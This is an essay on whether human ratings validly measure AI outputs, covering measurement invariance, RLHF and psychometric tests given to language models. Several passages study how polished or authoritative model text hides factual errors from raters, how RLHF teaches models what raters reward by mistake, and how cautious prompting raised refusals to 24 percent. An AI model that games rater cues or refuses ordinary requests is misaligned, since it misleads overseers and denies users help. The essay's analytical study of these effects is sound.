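# Can human ratings validly measure the outputs of AI systems whose abilities and limits differ from ours?

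## What is a human rating supposed to measure?

A human rating of an AI output is a score, a ranking or a choice between outputs that a person gives to judge quality. For example, a person picks the better of two chatbot answers, a banker marks a financial model point by point, or a listener says which of two synthetic voices sounds more natural. AI companies and researchers collect very large numbers of these ratings to decide which system is best, to train the next one, and to check the programs that now do much of the rating.

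People have rated each other's work for centuries, in schools, juries and editorial offices, and raters learned what to notice and what to infer from that work. AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses from people, so a rating may mean something different when the work comes from a machine. To find out whether it does, we need to know what the rating was meant to measure.

### Formats and uses

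The most familiar rating format is the numerical scale. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a study of how models write when their instructions arrive in pieces, three annotators read the same 50 pairs of texts and scored each text from 1 to 5 on five qualities of writing. They did not know which model had produced a text or how the other annotators had scored it.

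A separate part of that study used the other common format, a choice between two outputs. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, uses such choices to measure speech quality, on the grounds that people find it easier to pick the more natural of two voices than to score one, and do so more consistently. For text inside the video, it uses a three-point scale, because a comparison between two systems that both produce gibberish would end in a tie and hide that both had failed.

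Checklists break one large judgement into many small ones. BankerToolBench, a test of AI on the work of junior investment bankers, scores each piece of work against an average of 150 criteria written by bankers, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. In error marking, the rater marks every fault in the output, and the score is the number of faults. Machine translation researchers have long used a similar method. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, recall work from 2006 that counted how many edits a translator had to make to a machine's draft. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a meta-analysis of how researchers evaluate generated text, lists rarer formats such as best-worst scaling, in which the rater picks the best and the worst of a small set.

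The simplest use of human ratings is to compare systems. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that a paid professional has already completed. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good, and the agent's score is the share of projects where it is (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). The research group Epoch AI graded models on its own office tasks by the standards it applies to staff. The two leading models earned 65 percent of the marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

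Developers also use ratings to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, people rank several of a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several people judged the same outputs, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, they use the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Fourth, they adjust the original model until it tends to produce outputs that score well. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the original model directly on the raters' choices. With either approach, the model learns to produce what raters reward, including what they reward by mistake.

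Finally, human ratings are used to test AI judges, which are models that score outputs in place of people. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) states the usual test, which is that a good automatic method correlates well with human judgements. The AI judge in BankerToolBench passes this test. It agrees with the bankers who reviewed the outputs 88.2 percent of the time, while two of those reviewers agree with each other 84.6 percent of the time. Agreement rates can't establish whether the bankers' ratings were right.

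People's overall scores do not always seem to follow the criteria people themselves write. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) examined 102 checklist items that lowered an automatic grader's agreement with human ratings. On manual review, more than 85 percent of the items were sound, and most of the sound ones overlapped with criteria that people had written by hand.

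### Construct, reliability and validity

Psychologists and social scientists developed measurement theory to study properties that nobody can observe directly. In this theory, the *construct* is the property someone wants to measure, such as accuracy, usefulness or literary merit. *Reliability* is the consistency of ratings across raters and occasions. *Validity* is how well evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the construct for a given use.

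Suppose two people who know no Japanese judge whether 100 English translations are faithful to their Japanese originals. Each passes 80 and fails 20, and they give the same verdict on 96. Some of that agreement would come about by luck: two raters with those pass rates would agree on about 68 texts even if they judged at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a common index of reliability, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

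κ = (0.96 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.875

Most researchers would be pleased with that, but both raters judged the texts by how smoothly the English read. A bilingual checker now finds mistranslations in half the texts they passed and half the texts they failed, so the verdicts carry no information about faithfulness. They would still be a good measure of smoothness, so their validity depends on what they are used to measure.

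The example is invented, but Saphra and colleagues report that when raters have to combine many qualities into one preference, they put fluency ahead of factuality and consistency, and models that learn from those preferences do the same. Rating each quality on its own scale helps only partly. The scores still rise and fall together, which suggests that raters have trouble judging the qualities separately.

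### From an idea to a number

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that people who evaluate generative AI face the same difficulty social scientists have long faced in measuring ideology or democracy. They adapt a four-level scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The *background concept* is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, with an account of which observable things would reveal it. The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that produces the numbers, including the guidelines, the choice of raters and the rule for combining scores, and the *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

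Raters might be asked to "rate how helpful this answer is" on a scale from 1 to 5. As a background concept, helpfulness includes whether the answer addresses the question, is true, is short enough to use, suits what the person already knows, leaves them feeling better, and causes no trouble later. A systematized concept has to be more specific. It could define an answer as helpful to the degree that the person who asked achieves their goal by acting on it. The things to observe would then include whether the steps work when someone follows them and whether the answer respects the limits stated in the question. Another definition could be that an answer is helpful to the degree that the person who asked is glad to have had it.

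These definitions require different methods. To learn whether people get things done, raters have to try the steps or know the field well enough to predict what would happen. To learn whether people are glad of the answer, researchers have to ask those people rather than a panel of experts. Both methods can produce the same score, such as 4.3, so the score alone doesn't show which definition was used.

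The bare instruction skips the second level, so each rater supplies their own definition. Wallach and colleagues consider this omission typical of machine learning. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers without settling, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. According to Saphra and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers likewise gave annotators limited guidance in early work on RLHF when asking how helpful and how harmful a text was, and defended the vagueness as leaving room for varied human preferences. That seems a reasonable choice if the aim is to capture varied preferences, but it is a poor one if someone later reads the score as a sign that the answers were correct.

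Four processes connect the levels. Systematization, operationalization and application lead from the concept down to the numbers, and interrogation goes back over the result to ask whether it is valid. For an abstract concept nobody has a true score to compare with, so Wallach and colleagues offer seven partial tests instead:

| Kind of validity | What one would ask about the helpfulness score |
|---|---|
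| Face | Do the definition and the procedure look reasonable? |
| Content | Does the definition cover what matters, and does the procedure match the definition? |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with validated measures of the same or a similar thing? |
| Discriminant | Does it come apart from measures of something else, such as politeness? |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers already know about helpfulness? |
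| Predictive | Does it forecast something outside itself, such as whether the person has to ask again? |
| Consequential | What happens to people and systems when someone acts on it? |

A procedure that passes in one setting may fail in another, so they advise repeating the check whenever the use changes. Moving from rating work made by people to rating work made by machines seems to be such a change.

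### Cognitive profiles

A system's *cognitive profile* is the pattern of what it does well and badly, including its perception, memory, attention and typical errors. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) make the term precise. They propose testing a system and a broad sample of adults on ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and recording the percentage of people the system outperforms on each.

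We can usually assess people without such a chart. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out that an employer who hires adults takes a common base of perception, reasoning and communication for granted and looks only at how the candidates differ. The researchers found no such base in AI. They used results on more than 19,000 test items to estimate eight abilities in six systems, the newest of which was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Memory for facts was the strongest ability in five of the six. Planning, practical reasoning and keeping track of objects were the weakest, though the estimate for keeping track of objects was also the hardest to separate from the other abilities. Adults have a different profile, since hardly any of them lose track of a cup when it goes behind a box and none know as many facts as these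 systems.

People and AI models also differ in memory: people remember their own recent thinking, while a model may need a setting turned on to do so. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people new to the games solved all of them, while every leading model scored below 1 percent. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled a famous open problem in mathematics, was still doing badly on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that one of the two settings let the model retain its earlier reasoning as it played.

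By September this gap had largely closed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent for the next model, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent when the model is run with the foundation's own standard software. AI's profile of abilities and limits depends partly on the set-up and can change within months, so a rater's sense of what AI cannot do will become outdated just as fast.

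The unevenness that remains in the strongest models is harder to name. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes having Claude Fable 5.2 reconstruct a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He thought the work would have taken people months, and he found no major errors when he checked it. But the first version was joyless, though accurate, and the model did not detect this flaw. A research paper it wrote for him ran to 182 pages because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and cut nothing. A human scholar with that much skill would probably have seen both problems.

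AI systems may be hard to rate because of where their errors fall. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a pattern many users know, in which a system gives a crisp, correct answer to one prompt and then a plausible, confident and wrong answer to a prompt that looks almost the same. When a person answers a hard question correctly, that is decent evidence that they can answer a similar, easier one. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) concludes that human intuitions about how AI performance carries over from task to task are very inaccurate.

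### Evidence, or the thing itself

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. If twenty raters call the answer accurate, their ratings are *evidence* about a fact that doesn't depend on what they think, and in this case the evidence is misleading. Now suppose the chatbot tells a joke, and someone wants to know whether people find it funny. Twenty people say that they did. Some may be polite, but if the reports are honest there is nothing further to check, because their amusement is *the thing measured*.

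Depending on how it is used, a rating of the same output can measure the rater's response or provide evidence of the output's quality. A clinic might ask patients whether the warfarin answer reassured them because it wants to know how they responded, and in this case their response is worrying. An editor might treat a panel's scores as evidence that a joke has merit beyond the panel's own taste, which raises the old question of whether such merit exists.

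Coyne makes a similar distinction within RLHF. Annotators may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. They may also have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave, or they may simply stand in for its designers. These roles call for different raters and different checks. Questions of fact need raters who know the subject, and agreement among them suggests their answers are correct. If the question is about preferences, the raters should be a representative sample. There is no reason to expect them to agree, and a procedure that treats their disagreement as noise discards part of what it was meant to measure.

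Differences in cognitive profile threaten ratings used as evidence because those ratings depend on inference. A lay rater cannot see whether the warfarin answer is correct, so they infer it from *cues*, easily noticed features such as fluency or a confident tone, based on what those features have meant before. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a set of human answers are correct, and that 90 percent of the correct answers are polished but only 20 percent of the wrong ones are. By Bayes' rule, a polished answer is then correct with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 percent, so a rater who trusts polish does fairly well.

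Now let a language model polish everything, right or wrong. If half its answers are correct, a polished answer is correct half the time, and a rater who still assumes 82 percent overrates it. If 95 percent of its answers are correct, the same rater underrates it. The mistake can run in either direction, and it comes from applying to one kind of maker a rule that held for another. (Measurement invariance is the technical name for the condition that would exclude it.)

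A rating of amusement involves no such step. If a joke amuses people for reasons no human comic would have thought of, the rating still records their amusement. Such ratings can still be flawed because the panel may not resemble the audience. Saphra and colleagues note that choices between pairs also often fail to produce a consistent order, so a group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But these problems arise just as readily with jokes that people wrote.

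In practice, a single click often records both a judgment of correctness and a personal preference. A rater who prefers one medical answer to another may think it more likely to be correct, or may just have liked reading it, and the reward model receives the same signal either way. Coyne recommends that developers split the rating task into separate dimensions and choose the raters, instructions and method of combining scores for each.

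## When does the same score mean the same thing for human and machine work?

Suppose a rater gives a student's essay and a language model's essay 7 out of 10 each. To conclude that the essays are equally good, we have to assume that a 7 stands for the same level of quality in both cases. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, call this condition *measurement invariance*. They developed the concept to compare groups of people who take the same test, such as native and non-native speakers of its language, but it also applies to ratings.

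Let R be the score, Q the true quality of the work (on whatever property the score is meant to capture) and G the source of the work, human or AI. The rating is invariant if

P(R | Q, G) = P(R | Q)

A score means the same thing for human and machine work if, once we know how good a work is, knowing who made it doesn't help us predict its score. For example, works of quality 6 must have the same chance of getting a 5, a 6 or a 7 whether a person or a machine made them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this definition, taken from a 1993 paper by the psychometrician William Meredith.

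A rating is invariant when human and AI works of equal quality tend to get the same score. Their average scores can still differ, because the AI work should score higher if it is better. A difference in averages therefore can't show by itself whether the rating is invariant.

### Structure, slopes and intercepts

Invariance comes in degrees, and weaker degrees still permit some comparisons. Suppose that scores rise with quality in a straight line. For each source we can then write

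R = α + λQ + ε

Here α is the intercept, the average score for a work of zero quality. The slope λ is how many points the score rises for each unit of quality, and ε is random noise. Sühr and colleagues use the same equation for a question on a personality test, with the trait in place of quality.

The weakest requirement is equal structure, which matters when raters give several scores. Suppose they mark essays for evidence, logic, grammar and word choice. In human essays, the marks for evidence and logic rise and fall together, as do those for grammar and word choice, so a researcher treats the first pair as a measure of argument and the second as a measure of style. If the marks for AI essays group the same way, the researcher has some reason to think that "argument" names the same property in both. As long as each mark also rises with the property it is meant to measure, the scores can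 rank human essays against each other and AI essays against each other. If the marks for logic rise and fall with those for grammar in AI essays, the argument score may be measuring something else in those essays.

Equal slopes (metric invariance) let researchers compare quality differences within one source to those within the other. Two works from the same source that differ in quality by d will differ in score by λd on average, because the intercept cancels when we subtract. A researcher could therefore test whether a round of revision improves AI drafts as much as human drafts, but could not tell from the scores which drafts are better, since one source may have a higher intercept.

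Judging whether AI work is better or worse than human work by comparing their scores requires equal intercepts as well as equal slopes. The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index make this kind of comparison.

Meredith's definition is stricter still because it covers the whole distribution of scores, including the noise. If raters are less consistent on AI work, more weak AI works will pass a cutoff by luck, even when the averages match exactly.

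### A worked example

Suppose a rater's score is 0.4 times correctness plus 0.6 times polish, each out of 10. Quality here means correctness, which the rater judges accurately. Suppose also that in human work, polish always equals quality. A human work of quality 7 then scores 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 7 = 7. The score equals the quality for every human work, so testing the rater on human work would reveal no errors.

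If the same rater scores AI work in which polish is always 9, the score becomes 0.4Q + 5.4, so quality 5 scores 7.4 and quality 8 scores 8.6. AI work of quality 5 therefore scores higher than the human work of quality 7, and a 3-point difference in quality produces only a 1.2-point difference in score. The rater's rule hasn't changed, and the result would be the same if the rater didn't know which works came from a machine.

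The error can also go the other way. If the surface cue is fixed at 3, as might happen with a system that reasons well but writes badly, the score becomes 0.4Q + 1.8. AI work of quality 8 then scores 5.0, which is lower than the score for human work of quality 6.

| True quality | Score of human work | Score of AI work, polish 9 | Score of AI work, polish 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
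| 3 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 5.8 |

This rater scores the polished AI system too high when its quality is below 9. At quality 10 the rater scores it too low, because its polish no longer keeps up with its correctness. As polished systems improve, a rater like this will go from overrating them to underrating them.

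The smaller gap also makes good and bad AI work harder to tell apart. If each score includes random noise with a standard deviation of one point, a rater will correctly order a human work of quality 5 and one of quality 8 about 98 percent of the time. For AI works of the same qualities, the figure is about 80 percent. A researcher would need roughly six times as many ratings of the AI works to estimate the difference in quality equally well.

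Two AI systems can differ in the same way. In the table, a flawless work from the rough system scores 5.8, the same as a nearly worthless work from the polished one. Their slopes are equal, so the rater can fairly compare how much each system improves after an update. But their intercepts are 3.6 points apart, so a leaderboard that mixed the two would mostly reflect differences in polish. Experiments can establish which cues sway real raters, but the arithmetic is the same for any cue that varies with quality in one source and not in another.

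Automatic tests have a related problem. Sühr and colleagues point to MMLU, a widely used exam for language models that has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. On those two subjects alone, a model that scores 90 percent in law and 50 percent in chemistry averages 84 percent, while a model that scores 80 percent in law and 95 percent in chemistry averages 82 percent. The first model ranks higher, though nobody has shown that law is a better sign of general intelligence than chemistry. Developers tune models on different material, so Sühr and colleagues conclude that we can't take invariance between models for granted either.

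### When AI systems take tests made for people

Much of the direct evidence on invariance between people and AI systems comes from studies in which the AI system takes a questionnaire or an exam. These studies show what can happen when people apply an instrument calibrated on humans to something else. They don't measure how far human raters go wrong, because when someone rates an AI output, the person is the instrument and the output is the object of measurement.

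Sühr and colleagues explain that psychologists build such an instrument by starting from a theory of the trait, writing questions that should reflect it, giving them to a sample of the intended population, and estimating how strongly each question tracks the trait. They revise the questions until the statistical model fits. A score has a meaning only after this process, and that meaning applies to that population. A language model will answer the same questions and get a score, much as a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) had already objected that giving a language model a personality questionnaire assumes that the model has the trait and that a tool made for people can measure it.

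Human-looking averages on a questionnaire are weak evidence that a model's scores mean the same thing as a person's. Good questionnaires mix items such as "I worry about things" with reversed items such as "I keep my cool", and the scorer flips the answers to the reversed ones. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, so its average is 3 if there are equal numbers of each. Human averages on one Big Five personality test run from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model's average would look like an ordinary person's even though its answers didn't depend on the content of any question.

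Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that much of what looks like personality in models comes from response bias, a pull towards one end of the scale whatever the question says. They gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 language models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Their analysis separates each respondent's bias from the trait being measured. The trait pushes answers to ordinary and reversed items in opposite directions, while the bias pushes both the same way. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, their averages on the two kinds of item should therefore correlate negatively. For the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models.

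The researchers estimated that response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, against 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Suppose agreeing with any item on a questionnaire indicates anxiety. An anxious person who averages 4 with no response bias will get the same score as a model that would average 3 but leans one point towards agreement. The questionnaire may still look highly reliable for both people and models, because a steady bias makes answers consistent just as a steady trait does.

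These figures probably overstate the problem for the strongest models. Only ten of the 56 models were proprietary, and these were the most capable in the panel and showed less bias. Their typical bias was no larger than the human median on two of the five traits, though it was about twice the human median on two others.

Other studies find that the structure itself changes. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics including personality, empathy, values and well-being. A single component explained 47.1 percent of the variation in the questionnaire scores. The researchers call it the Pinocchio dimension because it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have an inner life. It also reflects how far a model avoids the socially desirable answer. A difference between two models on an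 empathy scale may therefore have little to do with empathy. Even closely related models can't be assumed to answer alike. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored 1.42 and −10.34 on this component, on a scale that ran from −10.34 to 8.05. This explanation of the component is only partial, because six properties that human annotators rated, including inner-life content and social desirability, explained 22.1 percent of the variation in how strongly items were tied to it.

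The response scale can change meaning too. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared answers by people and by language models to a questionnaire about using computers and mobile devices. On the computer questions, people chose the lowest answer 21.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.18 percent for the models. Someone relying on the models' answers would merge the two lowest categories and write only harder questions, whereas the human answers support keeping all the categories and adding both easier and harder questions.

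Some results are more favourable to the models. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the personality scores of 816 people and asked them to answer nine other questionnaires as those people would. The models reproduced the pattern of correlations between the human scales well. In a similar exercise with 272 people and 14 models, *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* reports that the models reproduced the human pattern but exaggerated it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found a different exaggeration, in which models standing in for survey respondents pushed distinct workplace attitudes towards one general good-or-bad axis on all four questionnaires tested. These models were imitating human respondents, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared the models with each other. A questionnaire might work tolerably for imitating people but fail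 for comparing models, so each use needs its own evidence of invariance.

Because exam questions have right answers, exam scores might be more comparable between people and chatbots than personality test scores. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) checked this on a school chemistry test and the quantitative section of a university entrance exam. They ran six chatbots 20 times each and compared the runs with the answers of 931 chemistry students and more than 4,800 exam candidates. For each question, they matched people and chatbots by the number of *other* questions they got right, then checked whether the two groups still differed in their chances of answering correctly. A difference that is constant across ability levels corresponds to unequal intercepts, while one that grows, shrinks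 or reverses with ability corresponds to unequal slopes.

Their preferred method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 exam questions. On one chemistry question about the conservation of matter, 98 percent of chatbot runs were correct, compared with 48 percent of students. Another question required noticing that gases measured "under the same conditions" have volumes in proportion to their amounts. On that question, 78 percent of students were correct, compared with 37 percent of chatbot runs. A student and a chatbot with the same total score can therefore have quite different strengths in chemistry.

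To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of human test-takers 50 times. The method flagged nothing on the entrance exam in any trial, though one of the ten flagged chemistry questions proved unstable. I would put less weight on the particular strengths and weaknesses they found, because the sample pooled old models such as GPT-4o with newer ones such as GPT-5.2.

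 They tell us about those systems, and newer models may do better on the same questions.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to replace tests made for humans with tests made for AI systems. That would remove one source of error, but the new tests would still need validating. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire written for language models. It yielded five interpretable factors, but the models' self-reports diverged from their behavior.

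### What carries over to human raters

A rater's habits resemble the calibration of a questionnaire, since the rater learned from human work how much weight to give each cue. In the worked example, polish adds points that have nothing to do with the property of interest, just as response bias does in the questionnaires. Reversed items expose response bias because the trait and the bias push the answer in opposite directions. Work that is polished but wrong, or rough but correct, does the same for raters. If polish and correctness always go together in the work being rated, nobody can tell which one a rater is responding to.

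A language model may have no personality for a test to measure, but this worry applies less to ratings of its outputs. A machine translation is faithful or unfaithful in the same sense as a human one, and a program runs or crashes whoever wrote it. For properties like these, the construct is the same for human and machine work, and only the link between construct and score is in doubt. It is less obvious that "sincerity" or "originality" refers to the same property in both.

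A change of rater can alter the scale as well. *Measuring Hate Speech*, a collection of online comments, has a scale built from human annotations. *Rating the Raters* (2026) rebuilt that scale from language models' annotations. Some of the survey items had different positions on the new scale, so the same distance between two items could mean different things on the two scales. But both scales ranked the comments in largely the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Sühr and colleagues mention a similar result for image classifiers. When researchers recreated two standard test sets, the models' ranking held up even though their accuracy scores changed. A ranking can hold up even when the scores are no longer comparable, but in the worked example the ranking also fails once human and AI works are in the same list.

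### Performance and competence

An invariant rating would measure how good an output is, but people often also want to infer what the system can do. Cognitive scientists separate the two by distinguishing performance from competence. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the psychologist Chaz Firestone's formulation, in which competence is the internal knowledge behind a capacity and performance is the behaviour we observe when a system exercises it. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because of panic.

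Millière and Rathkopf offer a more neutral version of the distinction between performance and competence, since it is contentious to say that a language model knows things. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily warn that an AI system's good result may not show real ability, but seldom consider that a system may have the ability despite a bad result.

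Millière and Rathkopf call this lopsidedness a sign of *anthropocentric bias*, which means holding AI systems to human standards without good reason and refusing to recognise competence that takes an unfamiliar form. Its counterpart, anthropomorphic bias, is the tendency to credit machines with human qualities too easily.

One form of the bias is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of the ability under test, when something else may have caused it. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models track grammar in two ways. They asked a model which of two sentences was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and they also checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. The second method often produced better results, which suggests that answering questions about grammar was an extra demand. In another case, people outperformed models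 on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

A model's answers can also depend on how much computation it uses. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. With few internal steps it favoured "jars", and with more steps it switched to the correct "glow sticks". The two settings that tripled OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 seem to show the same effect in a commercial system.

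The other form of the bias is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf say that a network can add even if its procedure is unlike the one taught in schools, provided that the procedure extends to new cases, which a memorised table of sums would not. A rater makes this mistake by marking down a correct proof merely because no mathematician would have approached it that way. But if the rating is meant to capture how much a proof helps human readers understand the theorem, an unfamiliar approach may be a real defect.

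The danger in this defence of machines is that someone can blame every failure on an outside factor. Millière and Rathkopf's own example shows how hard it is to tell which failures have an outside cause. Models did well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" and worse when the experimenters scrambled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took the drop as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models of the time did badly without tools. Settling the dispute requires knowing whether the failure arises in the parts of the system that produce its successes, which a score can't show.

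For many uses of ratings the dispute doesn't matter. A rater who gives a low mark to a wrong answer has made no error, even if the system might have answered correctly with more time, because the customer still received a wrong answer. Bias becomes a risk when someone concludes from the low mark that the system lacks the ability. A company choosing a model to use exactly as tested needs to know about its performance in that set-up, but a regulator who wants to know what the model could do for a more skilled user needs to know about its competence, and low ratings could be dangerously reassuring.

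### Does a rating concern only the output?

One could reply that the maker's cognitive profile matters only for this last inference, because a rater judges a text, a film or a piece of code, and two identical texts are equally good whoever wrote them. Philosophers dispute this for art, but it is clearly true of correctness. A rater who doesn't know the source will also treat identical texts alike.

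This is a good argument for hiding the source from raters, but it doesn't establish invariance. Invariance concerns works of equal quality, and works of equal quality are seldom identical. If x stands for a particular output, the chance that a work of quality Q from source G gets score R is

P(R | Q, G) = Σₓ P(R | x) · P(x | Q, G)

The first factor is the rater's response to the output, which is the same for human and AI work if the rater doesn't know the source. The second factor is which outputs of that quality the source tends to produce, and this depends on the source's cognitive profile. In the worked example, works of quality 5 have a polish of 5 if they are human and 9 if they are AI, so their scores differ by 2.4 points even though the rater responds only to what is on the page.

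The same formula shows when the reply succeeds. If the rater can check quality directly, for instance by running a program against a complete set of tests, then P(R | x) depends on x only through its quality. The mix of outputs then drops out of the sum, and the rating is invariant whatever the profiles are. The reply also succeeds if the rater's cues relate to quality in the same way in both sources, or if the rater's response is itself the thing being measured.

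Invariance can also fail when all the work is by humans. Zeinfeld and colleagues give the example of a mathematics question written in difficult prose, which puts second-language students at a disadvantage to classmates who are equally good at mathematics. But teachers and examiners have had a long time to learn about such cases, and the groups involved change slowly.

Telling raters the source of a work helps them correct its score only if they know how that source's polish relates to its quality. A rater who knew that one system's polish was always 9 could subtract 5.4 from a work's raw score and divide by 0.4 to recover its true quality. If the developer then released a new version whose polish followed its quality, as in human work, a work of quality 8 would get a raw score of 8, and the old correction would turn it into 6.5.

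## Which features of an output sway human raters?

Readers have good reason to judge a person's writing partly by its surface. Someone who can explain clearly how a mortgage works usually understands mortgages, because gaps in a writer's understanding tend to show in the explanation. Confidence can also be a sign of knowledge. People lose face when their firm claims turn out to be wrong, so those who know little about a subject often hedge or keep quiet. Both cues work because they are hard to fake. A person who knew nothing about mortgages would have to study them before they could sound like a lender.

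A language model can easily be made to write readable or confident-sounding text. Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues, in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, steered a model towards text that was easier or harder to read, and both reading times and readers' own judgements of difficulty changed as intended. A one-sentence instruction is enough to make a model sound confident. Such cues can also mislead us about people. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, cite research in which listeners found non-native speakers less credible. Their own experiments tested the effect of such cues in machine-written text.

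### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues had five language models of the time summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Before each request they added one of four instructions, or none. The instructions were to answer cautiously, as if the model didn't know the topic; authoritatively, as if it knew the topic very well; in simple words; or in technical ones. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see these instructions and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors in each answer. The researchers then checked a smaller set of answers more carefully themselves.

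| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, by crowdworkers' count | Answers with factual errors, by researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use technical words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

On the first three rows, the crowdworkers got the order of factual errors backwards. They marked the fewest in the authoritative answers, which had the most, and the most in the cautious answers, which had the fewest. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught a little over half of the flawed cautious answers and about one in eleven of the flawed authoritative ones. These shares are rough because the researchers checked only a subset. The same thing happened with answers that misreported the material in the user's request.

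Technical language had less effect on judgements of fact. The crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in the technical answers as in the simple ones, though the researchers found fewer in the technical ones. But the crowdworkers overlooked repetition in the technical answers, marking it in 3.2 percent of them, while the researchers found it in 15.2 percent.

The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. Besides changing their tone, models told to be cautious refused 24 percent of requests, up from 3.5 percent, and tended to give shorter answers with fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why the cautious answers had fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers thought they had more. The error rates come from 2023 models and probably overstate how often today's models get such things wrong.

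### What a single preference score leaves out

In another experiment in the same study, one group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors and misreporting of the user's material lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, made no difference, but they appeared in fewer than 1 percent of texts, so we can't tell from this experiment how raters would weigh them.

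Raters were instructed to base the overall score on how happy they would be to receive each answer. Errors they didn't notice wouldn't have made them less happy, so the scores may still have recorded their satisfaction quite accurately.

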